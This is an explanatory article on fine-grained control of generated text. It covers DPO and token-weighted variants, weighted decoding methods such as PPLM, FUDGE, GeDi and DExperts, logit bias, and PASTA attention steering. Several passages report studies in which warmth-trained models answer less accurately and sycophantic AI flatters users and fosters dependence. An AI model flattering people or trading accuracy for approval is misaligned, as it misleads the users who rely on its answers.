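# Fine-grained control of generated text, and whether it tracks human preferences

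## What does it mean to control text at a fine grain?

Fine-grained control of generated text means steering a language model by giving more or less weight to particular words or properties. A language model is a program that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. Fine-grained control is part of a wider field called controllable text generation, which covers requests about mood, topic, style, safety and wording. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys this field, whose methods range from careful instructions to retraining the whole model. Fine-grained methods act on a single word, a phrase in the instructions, or one property among several.

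Suppose a shop clerk has drafted this reply to a complaint: "We cancelled order 4471 on 3 March. We will refund £42.50 by 14 March. We cannot refund the delivery fee." The clerk asks a language model to make the reply warmer, keep every fact and stress the refund date.

### A date, a tone and a preference

The date is the easy part to check, because a text search will show whether "14 March" appears in the new reply. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (2021) calls explicit constraints like this hard control, and calls steering the mood or general topic soft control. Warmth falls under soft control. It is an attribute, a property the text should have, but no single word carries it and two readers may disagree about whether it is there.

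Hard and soft control overlap. The same paper points out that a text containing enough words about a topic will arguably be about that topic, so hard control can deliver soft control. That seems less reliable for tone, since plenty of cold letters contain "sorry" and "thank you". The instruction "stress the refund date" falls between the two kinds, because the date has to be present but also has to stand out to some degree, perhaps by moving to the first sentence. A token weight, a number that sets how much one word or word-piece counts, seems useful for this kind of instruction.

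The clerk also wants a reply that people will prefer to the draft, though the request doesn't say so. Preferences may differ from person to person, and the customer may like a frank apology that the shop's lawyer would strike out. Liang and colleagues use customer service as an example of where a positive tone is expected without being requested, but they also say that no absolute standard makes positive text better than neutral text.

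### How a model arrives at the next word

Language models read and write tokens, each a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary. "14 March" takes at least two. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ already written, the model computes a score called a logit, $z_v$, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

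where $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. The program picks a token from it, often by a weighted random draw, appends that token to the text and computes again. The probability of a complete response $y$ with $T$ tokens is therefore a product of single steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Liang and colleagues define controlled generation by making the probability of each token depend on a control condition as well as on the preceding tokens. So even a request about the whole text, such as a request for warmth, has to take effect through the choice of individual tokens.

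Suppose the reply so far reads "Your refund will arrive" and only three continuations matter: "soon" with a logit of 2, "by" with 1 and "on" with 0. The softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1.5 to the logit of "by" changes the probabilities to 36%, 59% and 5%. Adding 1.5 to all three logits would change nothing, because only the differences between them matter. Since "soon" probably ends the sentence and "by" probably leads to a date, one small change to a logit can determine whether the reply contains a date. Adding 1.5 to the logit of "by" at every step would also put "by" in places where it does not belong.

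### From preferences to a training loss

No logit measures whether customers like a reply. Developers get at that through comparisons. They show a person two responses to one prompt $x$, and the person marks one as better. The outcome is a preference pair: a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). To turn such choices into numbers, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x, y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

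$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x, y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x, y_1)} + e^{r^*(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Because each response gets a single number, a warm reply with the wrong date and a curt reply with the right one could have the same reward, and we couldn't tell why from the number alone.

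A reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, estimates these hidden rewards. Developers train it on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma\big( r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l) \big) \right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The loss is small when the preferred response gets a clearly higher score than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this stage.

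Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the penalised objective. For a reward $r$, the best possible model $\pi$ takes the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and reweights each response by its reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. Let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log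 \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a whole response. Averaged over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\, [h(y_w) - h(y_l)] \big) \Big]$$

The formula has no place for single words, but they are in there. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Write $\rho_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$ for the log-ratio of one token. For one pair, with $T_w$ tokens in the preferred response and $T_l$ in the rejected one, the loss becomes

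$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \rho_t^{w} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \rho_t^{l} \right)$$

where the superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark which response a token belongs to. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO in this token-by-token form. No coefficient stands in front of any single $\rho_t$. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, write a more general version with a weight $c_t$ on each token, and setting every $c_t$ to 1 gives back plain DPO.

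Because the weights are equal, the loss depends only on each response's total log-ratio. If "sorry" has a log-ratio of 0.9 and a comma has 0.1, swapping the two numbers doesn't change the loss. Equal weights also mean that, within one pair, a training step pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, with the same factor applied to each push. If a curt reply lost because of "That is our policy", the step also pushes down the log-probability of its correct date, "14 March".

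Tokens with equal weights can still have different effects, because their log-ratios come to differ. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues therefore argue that DPO does some credit assignment, meaning that it divides a judgement about a whole response among its tokens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this division as implicit in the original method. Ji and Wan (2026) argue in *TLRS-DPO* that implicit credit assignment is not enough when correctness depends on a few symbols, such as a constant in a calculation or an operator in a program. The digits of the refund date matter in the same way, and token-weighted versions of DPO try to give such tokens more influence.

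### Attribution, and links that mislead

One source of weights is attribution, which gives each input token a share in a model's output. Deletion is the simplest kind. Suppose the clerk's draft is in the prompt, and the model gives "14" a probability of 90% after "will arrive by". Deleting the date from the draft lowers that probability to 5%, while deleting "order" instead changes it by one percentage point, so the date gets a large share and "order" hardly any. Other methods use gradients, attention, or Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many combinations of deletions.

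*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses a method close to deletion during training. The method runs the same response through the model with and without a block of context, then scores each response token from 0 to 1 by how much the next-token distribution changes. Like deletion, it measures the effect of leaving something out, but it assigns the scores to output tokens.

An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the output depends on, even if the output shouldn't depend on it. This becomes a serious problem when the training data contain a spurious correlation, in which a feature is statistically linked to the preference label for some reason other than making the response better. For example, if the shop's clearest writer also likes exclamation marks, customers may prefer her replies for their clarity, but most of the preferred replies will contain exclamation marks.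 A reward model trained on the pairs may then come to score exclamation marks highly, and a faithful attribution of that model would give them a large share of the score. Even with every step working as designed, token weights taken from that attribution would train the next model to write more exclamation marks.

Assertiveness is a plausible real case. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had separate groups of crowdworkers rate the assertiveness and overall quality of model outputs, and found a correlation of 0.68. They say the causal direction is hard to determine, since good responses may simply come across as assertive. Their other result is harder to explain that way. They used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with their own careful annotation of a subset. Crowdworkers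 underestimated factual errors in general, and did so more when the text was assertive. Hosking et al. admit that their own annotations are not a neutral standard, but the pattern suggests that a confident tone can earn approval partly by hiding mistakes.

### Where a weight can act

A weight can be applied to the next-token distribution, as in the example of adding 1.5 to "by". *Efficient and Training-Free Control of Language Generation* (2022) is based on the premise that certain attributes are closely tied to certain tokens, so raising or lowering those tokens' probabilities controls the attribute. Some methods get the adjustments from a classifier instead of a fixed list of words.

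A weight can also act on attention to the prompt. A model computes each next-token distribution by combining information from earlier tokens. Attention is the set of numbers, recomputed at every step, that determines how much each earlier token contributes. Software can scale up the attention to "14 March" in the clerk's draft. This favours no particular output token, so the date might move to the front of the reply or appear twice, or the reply might not visibly change.

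The last place to put a weight is the training loss, where Zhao and colleagues put $c_t$. A weight there needs training data and changes the model itself, so its effect carries over to later prompts, whereas weights on the distribution or on attention can apply to just one reply. Retraining would make no sense for stressing one date in one letter, but it might be worthwhile for a company whose model keeps getting dates wrong.

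### Changed, preserved, preferred

Someone who proposes a method for controlling text may claim that the output changed as requested, that the rest of the meaning stayed the same, or that people prefer the result. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Researchers usually test whether the requested change was made by measuring control effectiveness, the share of outputs that have the attribute according to a stated measure, most often a classifier. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) average the results of three sentiment classifiers because two classifiers can give very different results on the same texts. But a reply such as "We are so sorry, and we completely understand! Your refund will reach you in April" could pass all three because it is warm, even though it is false, and the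 customer waiting for the money may well prefer the original. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment control, as they define it, is about matching the intended tone and does not require the model to put factual accuracy first.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report a similar effect in real models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations, had the model responses rewritten to be warmer while aiming to keep the same content, and trained five models on the rewrites. Human raters confirmed that the new models sounded warmer. On questions with checkable answers, the models' probability of error rose by 7.43 percentage points on average (the abstract gives 10 to 30 points). When the researchers trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, the change ranged from 3 points more errors to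 13 fewer, so training itself probably did not cause the increase. The study measured answers to new questions, not whether each rewrite kept its facts, so it is only indirect evidence about the clerk's request, but it suggests that changing the tone may change other things too.

A model can trivially preserve meaning by returning the clerk's draft unchanged, but the result is no warmer and nobody has a reason to prefer it. A reply that keeps all the facts, opens with the date and gushes for three paragraphs satisfies the full request, since it is warm by most measures, but many customers would still prefer the draft.

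People may also prefer text that fails on the other two counts. "The money will be with you tomorrow" is no warmer than the draft and gets the date wrong, but a customer who doesn't know the date is wrong may like it best. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a subtler case in three experiments with 2,405 participants. Participants read responses from, or chatted with, an AI system that either affirmed their side of a personal conflict or did not. In the live chats, the affirming system left people about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still trusted it more and rated its responses higher (by about 9%, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title).

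In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth of style separately from affirmation in content, and style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Tone and substance can therefore be separated in prepared replies, even though they changed together when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth. As far as anyone can tell, the high ratings accurately reflected what participants liked rather than carelessness, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would only have confirmed this.

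## How can the next word's probabilities be reweighted?

One way to make a reply warmer, without changing the language model itself, is to adjust its next-token probabilities just before picking a token. This is usually called weighted decoding. It needs a second source of information, normally a classifier, to score how well each possible token would serve the requested attribute.

### A derivation from Bayes' rule

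Let $a$ stand for the attribute, such as positive sentiment. We want the probability of the next token $v$ given the prompt, the text so far and the condition that the text has the attribute. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}, a) = \frac{p(a \mid x, y_{<t}, v)\; p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(a \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every $v$, so it only rescales the result. The second factor on top is the model's ordinary next-token probability. The first is the probability that the text has the attribute once $v$ joins it, and a classifier can estimate that. Call the estimate $s_v$. Most methods raise it to a power $\lambda$, the control strength:

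$$p_\lambda(v) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; s_v^{\lambda}}{\sum_u p(u \mid x, y_{<t})\; s_u^{\lambda}}$$

A strength of 0 leaves the original distribution unchanged. A strength of 1 applies Bayes' rule, so the reweighted probabilities are exact if the classifier's estimates are exact.

Suppose the text so far is "The service was" and there are only three candidates for the next token. At strength 1, multiplying each token's original probability by its classifier score gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "great", 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "fine" and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for "awful". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.51, gives the new probabilities. Strength 4 raises each classifier score to the fourth power before multiplying.

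| Token | Model's probability | Classifier score | Strength 1 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| fine | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |

At strength 1, "fine" is still the most likely token because the model's higher probability for "fine" outweighs the classifier's higher score for "great". "Great" becomes more likely than "fine" above a strength of about 2.3.

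When the strength is above 1, the formula no longer computes the probability of anything in particular. A strength of 4 treats one classifier score as if four independent classifiers had all produced it. Yang and Klein (2021) note in *FUDGE* that the strength would be easy to change, but they keep it at 1 because other values depart from Bayes' rule. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) go above 1 in *GeDi* to push harder towards the requested class.

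Weighted decoding adds $\lambda \log s_v$ to each token's logit. A later method, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), adds $\beta s_v$ instead, where $s_v$ is a number from 0 to 1 that a scoring model gives each of the language model's top $k$ candidates. Dropping the logarithm matters most for the tokens with the lowest scores. The logarithm of a score near zero is a large negative number, so one confident mistake by the classifier can rule a token out completely. Adding $\beta s_v$ changes the odds between two candidates by at most a factor of $e^\beta$. With $\beta = 4$, the three probabilities are 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03, so "awful" can still be chosen.

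### What strength does to meaning and fluency

The clerk's draft ends with "We cannot refund the delivery fee." Say the program has just written "We", and the model, with the draft in its prompt, gives "cannot" a probability of 0.9 and "can" 0.1. A sentiment classifier, which has no access to the shop's policy, might score the two words at 0.3 and 0.8. At strength 1, the reweighted probability of "cannot" is 77%. At strength 4 it drops to 15%, and the reply will most likely promise a refund that the shop doesn't intend to give. The model's probabilities still favor "cannot" by 9 to 1, but the classifier's weighting toward "can" has grown from under 3 to 1 to about 51 to 1.

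Fluency suffers similarly, because the classifier acts at every step, including steps where no suitable token exists. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows this with the opening "The potato" and a request for military topics. At the lowest of three strengths, the text describes a popular vegetable. At the middle strength, an army attacks the potato plant as part of an anti-pest campaign. At the highest, the potato becomes one of the world's first war weapons and the sentence collapses into "it was war war for war". Just before the collapse, the steered model's top token was "war", while the unsteered model's most likely tokens were the beginning of "domesticated", "vegetables" and "crops". Each forced word becomes part of the context for the next step, which makes further damage more likely.

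Researchers often measure fluency with perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a separate language model. Lower is usually better, but repetitive text can have misleadingly low perplexity, so Gu and colleagues also count distinct word sequences. In their test of one method for steering text toward positive sentiment, average perplexity rose from 22 without control to 41 with it, and a classifier's average positivity score rose from 27% to 48%.

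### Four ways to compute the push

The well-known methods differ mainly in how they get attribute information, and each of the four below addresses a weakness in the others.

PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced, doesn't multiply probabilities directly. It changes the model's memory of the text so far. As a transformer, the standard type of language model, processes each token, it stores vectors known as keys and values, and later steps draw on these through attention. Before each new token, PPLM works as follows:

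1. It runs the model and computes how likely the attribute is, according to a small attribute model.
2. It computes the gradient of that score, which is the direction in which a small change to the stored vectors would raise the score fastest.
3. It moves the stored vectors a short way in that direction, usually repeating the update 3 to 10 times.
4. It runs the model again from the altered vectors and draws a token from the resulting distribution.

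The attribute model can be a list of topic words, in which case the score is the total probability of those words coming next. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier. Without constraints, this process soon produces strange text that scores well on the classifier, so PPLM penalizes the distance between the altered distribution and the original. It also draws each token from a blend of the two, $\tilde p^{\,\gamma} p^{\,1-\gamma}$ rescaled to sum to one, where $\tilde p$ is the altered distribution and $\gamma$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

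PPLM's contribution was steering a large model without retraining it, using attribute models with 100,000 times fewer parameters. Changing the stored vectors also raises the probability of related words that are not on the list. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws". Dathathri and colleagues argue that plain weighted decoding with a word list cannot do this, and their human raters found PPLM's text on topic more often. However, PPLM makes generation much slower. On a large version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token with PPLM and 0.06 seconds without it.

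FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, returns to multiplying probabilities, but its classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, since the unfinished text may show no sign of it yet. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text off after every token and have the classifier predict the final label from each fragment. During generation, the classifier scores the model's 200 most likely next tokens, and the program multiplies and rescales the probabilities as in the worked example.

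Poetry shows the benefit of looking ahead. FUDGE had to write a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables, writing "clear" would have put the rhyme on the eighth, so FUDGE wrote "pretty" first and ended the line "That's pretty clear." Across 154 openings from Shakespeare's sonnets, FUDGE satisfied a rule-based checker of metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for PPLM. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, which mostly reflects the checker's limitations. The constraint reduced fluency somewhat, with perplexity rising from 44 to 71.

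FUDGE can also combine attributes by adding the logarithms of several classifiers' scores. This assumes that the attributes are independent given the text so far. Metre and rhyme are nearly independent, but warmth and formality probably aren't, and a clerk who asked for both might find that each classifier counteracts the other.

Scoring candidates one at a time is expensive, which is why FUDGE stops at 200. GeDi, published seven months earlier, had found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. It uses a class-conditional language model, meaning one trained on texts that each begin with a label such as "positive" or "negative". Given a label, this model predicts how a text of that kind continues. GeDi runs it twice at each step, once per label, and turns the two predictions into a classifier with Bayes' rule. For the first token, with both labels equally likely beforehand,

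$$s_v = \frac{p(v \mid \text{positive})}{p(v \mid \text{positive}) + p(v \mid \text{negative})}$$

If "great" has a probability of 0.09 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one, its score is 0.9, the figure used in the table. For later tokens, GeDi uses the probability of the whole text so far under each label and adjusts it for length.

Comparing the labels also cancels biases that they share. Krause and colleagues trained their sentiment model on film reviews, so it gives "cinematic" a high probability almost anywhere. But it does so under both labels, so the word's score stays near 0.5. When they generated text directly from this class-conditional model, it tended to turn any opening into a film review. When they used it to guide GPT-2, it could change the tone of book passages while keeping them recognizable as book passages. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, more than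 30 times faster than PPLM. In addition to the multiplication, it deletes tokens with low class scores, which steers the text more aggressively.

DExperts, which Alisa Liu and colleagues published in 2021, also relies on two contrasting models, an expert trained on text with the attribute and an anti-expert trained on text without it. It skips the conversion into a classifier score. Following Gu and colleagues' account of the equations, the new logit is

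$$z'_v = z_v + \lambda \,(z_v^{+} - z_v^{-})$$

where $z_v^{+}$ and $z_v^{-}$ are the logits from the expert and the anti-expert. This multiplies the base probability by $(p^{+}_v / p^{-}_v)^\lambda$. The ratio for "great" in the GeDi example is 9, and ratios of 1.5 for "fine" and 1/9 for "awful" would match their classifier scores in the table. At strength 1, "great" would then rise to 70%, compared with 35% under Bayes' rule. A classifier score can't go above 1, but a ratio has no ceiling. Strength settings therefore mean little outside the method they belong to. In their sentiment experiments Gu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.6 for DExperts, to 6 for FUDGE and to 120 for GeDi.

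Lorandi and Belz class GeDi and DExperts as hybrids because both train extra models and change the next-token distribution. The extra models became the main objection to these methods. In *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) note that they need a separate language model for each value of an attribute, so controlling for six emotions would require keeping several models in memory. Shin, Kim and Ko prefer FUDGE and two of its successors, Director and DASC. Director gives the language model a second output layer that scores every token for the attribute in the same pass. DASC attaches attribute information to each token in the vocabulary and uses fewer parameters. In their timings on a small dialogue model, FUDGE took about 3.1 milliseconds per token and each successor took about 1.1.

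For ordinary requests the bigger change was instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what its prompt asks. GPT-2 only continued text, so it needed outside steering to stay positive, but a later model can follow the instruction "be positive". Shin and colleagues tested such a prompt on Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and concluded that decoding methods were still more useful, though their results are less clear. The prompt produced the requested emotion 76.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for Director running on the same model. For dialogue acts, such as asking a question or making a commitment, prompting scored 40% and Director 71%, but Director was running on a small model called DialoGPT. On a second dataset, Director scored 67% for dialogue acts with DialoGPT and 41% with Llama 2, so the choice of model may explain much of the gap.

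### Strength that changes from token to token

A fixed strength has to be high enough for the places where the attribute belongs and low enough to leave everything else alone. Gu and colleagues' CAT-PAW adds a regulator to existing methods, which multiplies the strength by a factor $f$ at each position. The simpler version of the regulator takes a list $W$ of words related to the attribute and adds up their probabilities under the unsteered model:

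$$f = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.01, the setting for military topics in PPLM, the regulator applies a fifth of the usual strength at a position where military words have a combined probability of 0.2%, and double where they have 2%. In the potato example, it kept the strength low until the text had naturally reached the British navy in the Napoleonic wars, then raised it so that military words could appear.

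The sentiment list contains both positive and negative words because a place that suits one kind also suits the other. After "The fruit tastes", the model might be about to write "awful", but "delicious" would also fit, so a push towards the positive can help. After "Your refund will arrive by", hardly any sentiment word is likely, so the classifier would have almost no influence and would probably not change the date.

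To test this, Gu and colleagues used two openings that are hard to continue cheerfully, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". They fitted a straight line to the rise in perplexity as positivity increased. With the regulator, FUDGE's slope fell from 72 to 18, so 10 extra percentage points of positivity raised perplexity by about 2 points instead of 7. On 15 more neutral openings, the slope fell from 54 to 37. The regulator seems to help most where the attribute and the context clash, which fits the explanation behind it. They also built a version that learns where attribute words belong, but it did no better overall than the word list, possibly because its training labels were automatic guesses. The word list has trouble with words that have several senses. For example, "company" and "tank" may or may not be military, and the regulator can confuse the two senses.

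ECO Decoding, from November 2025, needs no word list. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely. At each step, Shin and colleagues compute it over the top candidates, once for the language model's probabilities and once for the classifier's. Each entropy $e$ then sets an exponent

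$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e}$$

and the new distribution is proportional to $p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha_{\text{LM}}} \times s_v^{\lambda \alpha_{\text{C}}}$, with LM for the language model and C for the classifier. Low entropy gives a higher exponent, so whichever of the two is more certain counts for more. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the formula and the rest of the argument agree on this.) If the clerk's model gives "14" a probability of 90% and the classifier is roughly indifferent, the model's exponent will be the larger one and the date is fairly safe.

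The adjustment has a limited range. Shin and colleagues always pick the most probable token, so only the ratio between the exponents matters. Both exponents lie between 1 and 2, which keeps the effective strength between half and twice $\lambda$. CAT-PAW, by contrast, can bring the effective strength close to zero.

ECO Decoding is based partly on the idea that grammar leaves little choice of word at some positions. The average entropy in DialoGPT was 3.0 for prepositions and 4.8 for nouns, so changing the probabilities at a noun should do less harm to the grammar. Auxiliary verbs, which are also grammatical words, don't fit this pattern, as their average was 5.1. With grammar scores held about level, ECO Decoding raised the share of responses with the requested emotion from 77% to 81% for FUDGE and from 80% to 83% for Director. On Llama 2, the gain was only 0.2 points on the same test but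 2.7 points on a second dataset. ECO Decoding added at most 1.5% to the time per token.

### Setting the numbers by hand

Logit bias uses no classifier. The user picks a fixed number $b_v$ to add to a token's logit, like the 1.5 added to "by" in the refund sentence. This multiplies the token's odds by $e^{b_v}$, about 4.5 here. A large negative bias effectively bans the token. Weighted decoding can be seen as a logit bias that the program recalculates at each step, with $b_v = \lambda \log s_v$.

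A fixed bias takes little compute and is predictable, and it suits requests such as never using a certain word. But it applies to tokens, which don't always match words. "Refund" with a capital letter and "refund" after a space may be different tokens, and a rare name may be split into several tokens that also occur in other words. Banning one of these tokens can block words the user didn't mean to ban.

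*A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* bases the bias on a word's meaning and its position in the text. Each word $v$ gets a bonus of $\lambda \max(0, \cos(v, w))$, where $\cos(v, w)$ measures how close its vector is to that of a keyword $w$. Related words get a smaller bonus than the keyword itself, which helps build a context where the keyword fits. The strength $\lambda$ rises exponentially as the text approaches its maximum length. When there is only enough room left for the missing keywords, the program forces them in, and it doesn't let the text end before then. This guarantees that "refund" will appear somewhere. The method would work less well for the clerk's date, because the vectors for "15" and "14" are probably very close, so both would get nearly the same bonus.

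All of these methods need some access to the model's logits. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, has that access and can apply any bias. Users of a hosted model can apply biases only if the provider accepts them through its programming interface. In 2020, Krause and colleagues released code that steered OpenAI's GPT-3 through such an interface. A provider can offer logit bias for one model and drop it for the next, so only the documentation for a particular model is a reliable source on whether it is supported.

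### When a positive word makes a negative sentence

A method that scores words in isolation will still push towards "great" after "The delivery was not", which produces a complaint. PPLM's word lists and a fixed logit bias both have this problem. FUDGE's classifier takes the whole fragment as input, including "not", and GeDi's two predictions also depend on the preceding words. Both could in principle learn that "great" after "not" expresses a complaint. Whether they do depends on how many such sentences were in their training data, and on whether the negation is in a longer construction, such as "I wouldn't go so far as to call it great".

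Irony is harder, because the evidence often comes later. A message that begins with "Great" may go on to say "another cancelled order". When the program chooses the first word, even a classifier trained to predict the finished text can only average over sincere and ironic continuations. If most of its training texts were sincere, it will give "Great" a high score. A higher control strength magnifies the error. If the score is 0.9 in a context where the right value is 0.5, the token's weight is 1.8 times too large at strength 1 and more than 10 times too large at strength 4.

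Sometimes the words carry the attribute but the text as a whole does not. When PPLM was steered towards positive sentiment, it continued "My dog died" with "when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!" A classifier may well count this as a success because it contains "wonderful" and "gift", but few readers would find it uplifting.

Whether a word counts as positive or negative also depends on the kind of text. Gu and colleagues compiled their sentiment words from film, product and business reviews, partly by frequency. Their negative list includes "apology", "apologize" and "cancelled", which makes sense for reviews, where people mention apologies when something has gone wrong. The positive list includes "worrying", perhaps from phrases such as "without worrying". These labels do little harm in CAT-PAW's regulator, which pools the two lists. But a method that used them to make positive words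 more likely and negative words less likely would steer the clerk's reply away from apologizing and from saying that the shop cancelled the order.

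## How can parts of a prompt be given more weight?

The clerk's instruction "stress the refund date" refers to words already in the prompt. It makes more sense to mark "14 March" in the draft and give it more weight in the model's computation than to train a classifier for "stresses the date". Methods for adding this weight act on attention, the final logits, or the vectors that carry information between layers.

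### Attention weights add up to one

A transformer keeps a vector for every token, called its hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head turns every hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token up to that point and puts the results through a softmax:

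$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Because the weights add up to one, a phrase can gain weight only if other tokens lose it.

The values matter as well. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) breaks the model's output down by source token, and each token's contribution depends both on its attention weight and on how well its value lines up with the output. Extra attention to "14 March" would therefore achieve little in a head whose values carry no information about dates. (Whether attention weights explain an output at all is a separate dispute.)

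### PASTA: turning down everything else

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach), the best-known method for steering attention. The user marks part of the prompt. In certain attention heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every unmarked token by 0.01, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again.

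Suppose the marked phrase "14 March" has a weight of 0.10 in some attention head and everything else shares the other 0.90. Dividing the rest by 100 shrinks the 0.90 to 0.009, so the date's share becomes 0.10/0.109, or about 0.92. A phrase that started with 0.01 would end up with about 0.50, and one that started with 0.001 with only 0.09. Scaling the marked tokens up by 100 would have the same effect, as would adding $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to their scores before the softmax, so the method is the attention counterpart of a logit bias. Multiplying also keeps the proportions inside the marked phrase, so if "14" had twice the weight of "March", it still does.

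Heads have different functions, and PASTA steers only some of them. To choose which, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, then ranked the heads for each task by how well the model performed. They kept only the heads near the top of all four rankings. For LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, this left between 25 and 86 heads. When they steered every head, the model did worse at one task than with no steering, probably because it lost too much of the rest of the prompt.

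A program can score all four tasks, so the tests measured task accuracy. The model had to:

- give a person's occupation in JSON, a data format;
- replace "he" and "she" with "they";
- find an occupation in a biography whose later sentences might distract from it;
- complete a sentence with a new fact after reading both the old fact and the new one.

LLaMA-7B averaged 67% with a plain prompt, 73% when the prompt included three worked examples, and 95% with PASTA. PASTA's average fell to 86% when the attention heads were chosen without using the task being tested, which is a fairer estimate of how it would perform on a new task.

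PASTA did badly in one case that the averages don't show. With GPT-J, another open model, it raised the share of valid JSON from 29% to 92%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%. The instruction was marked, but the biography containing the occupation was not. Choosing attention heads for that task alone fixed most of the problem (86% valid, 79% right). Simply rewording the instruction, without steering, also helped (63% valid, 50% right). The clerk could have the same problem if marking "make it warmer" drew weight away from the facts.

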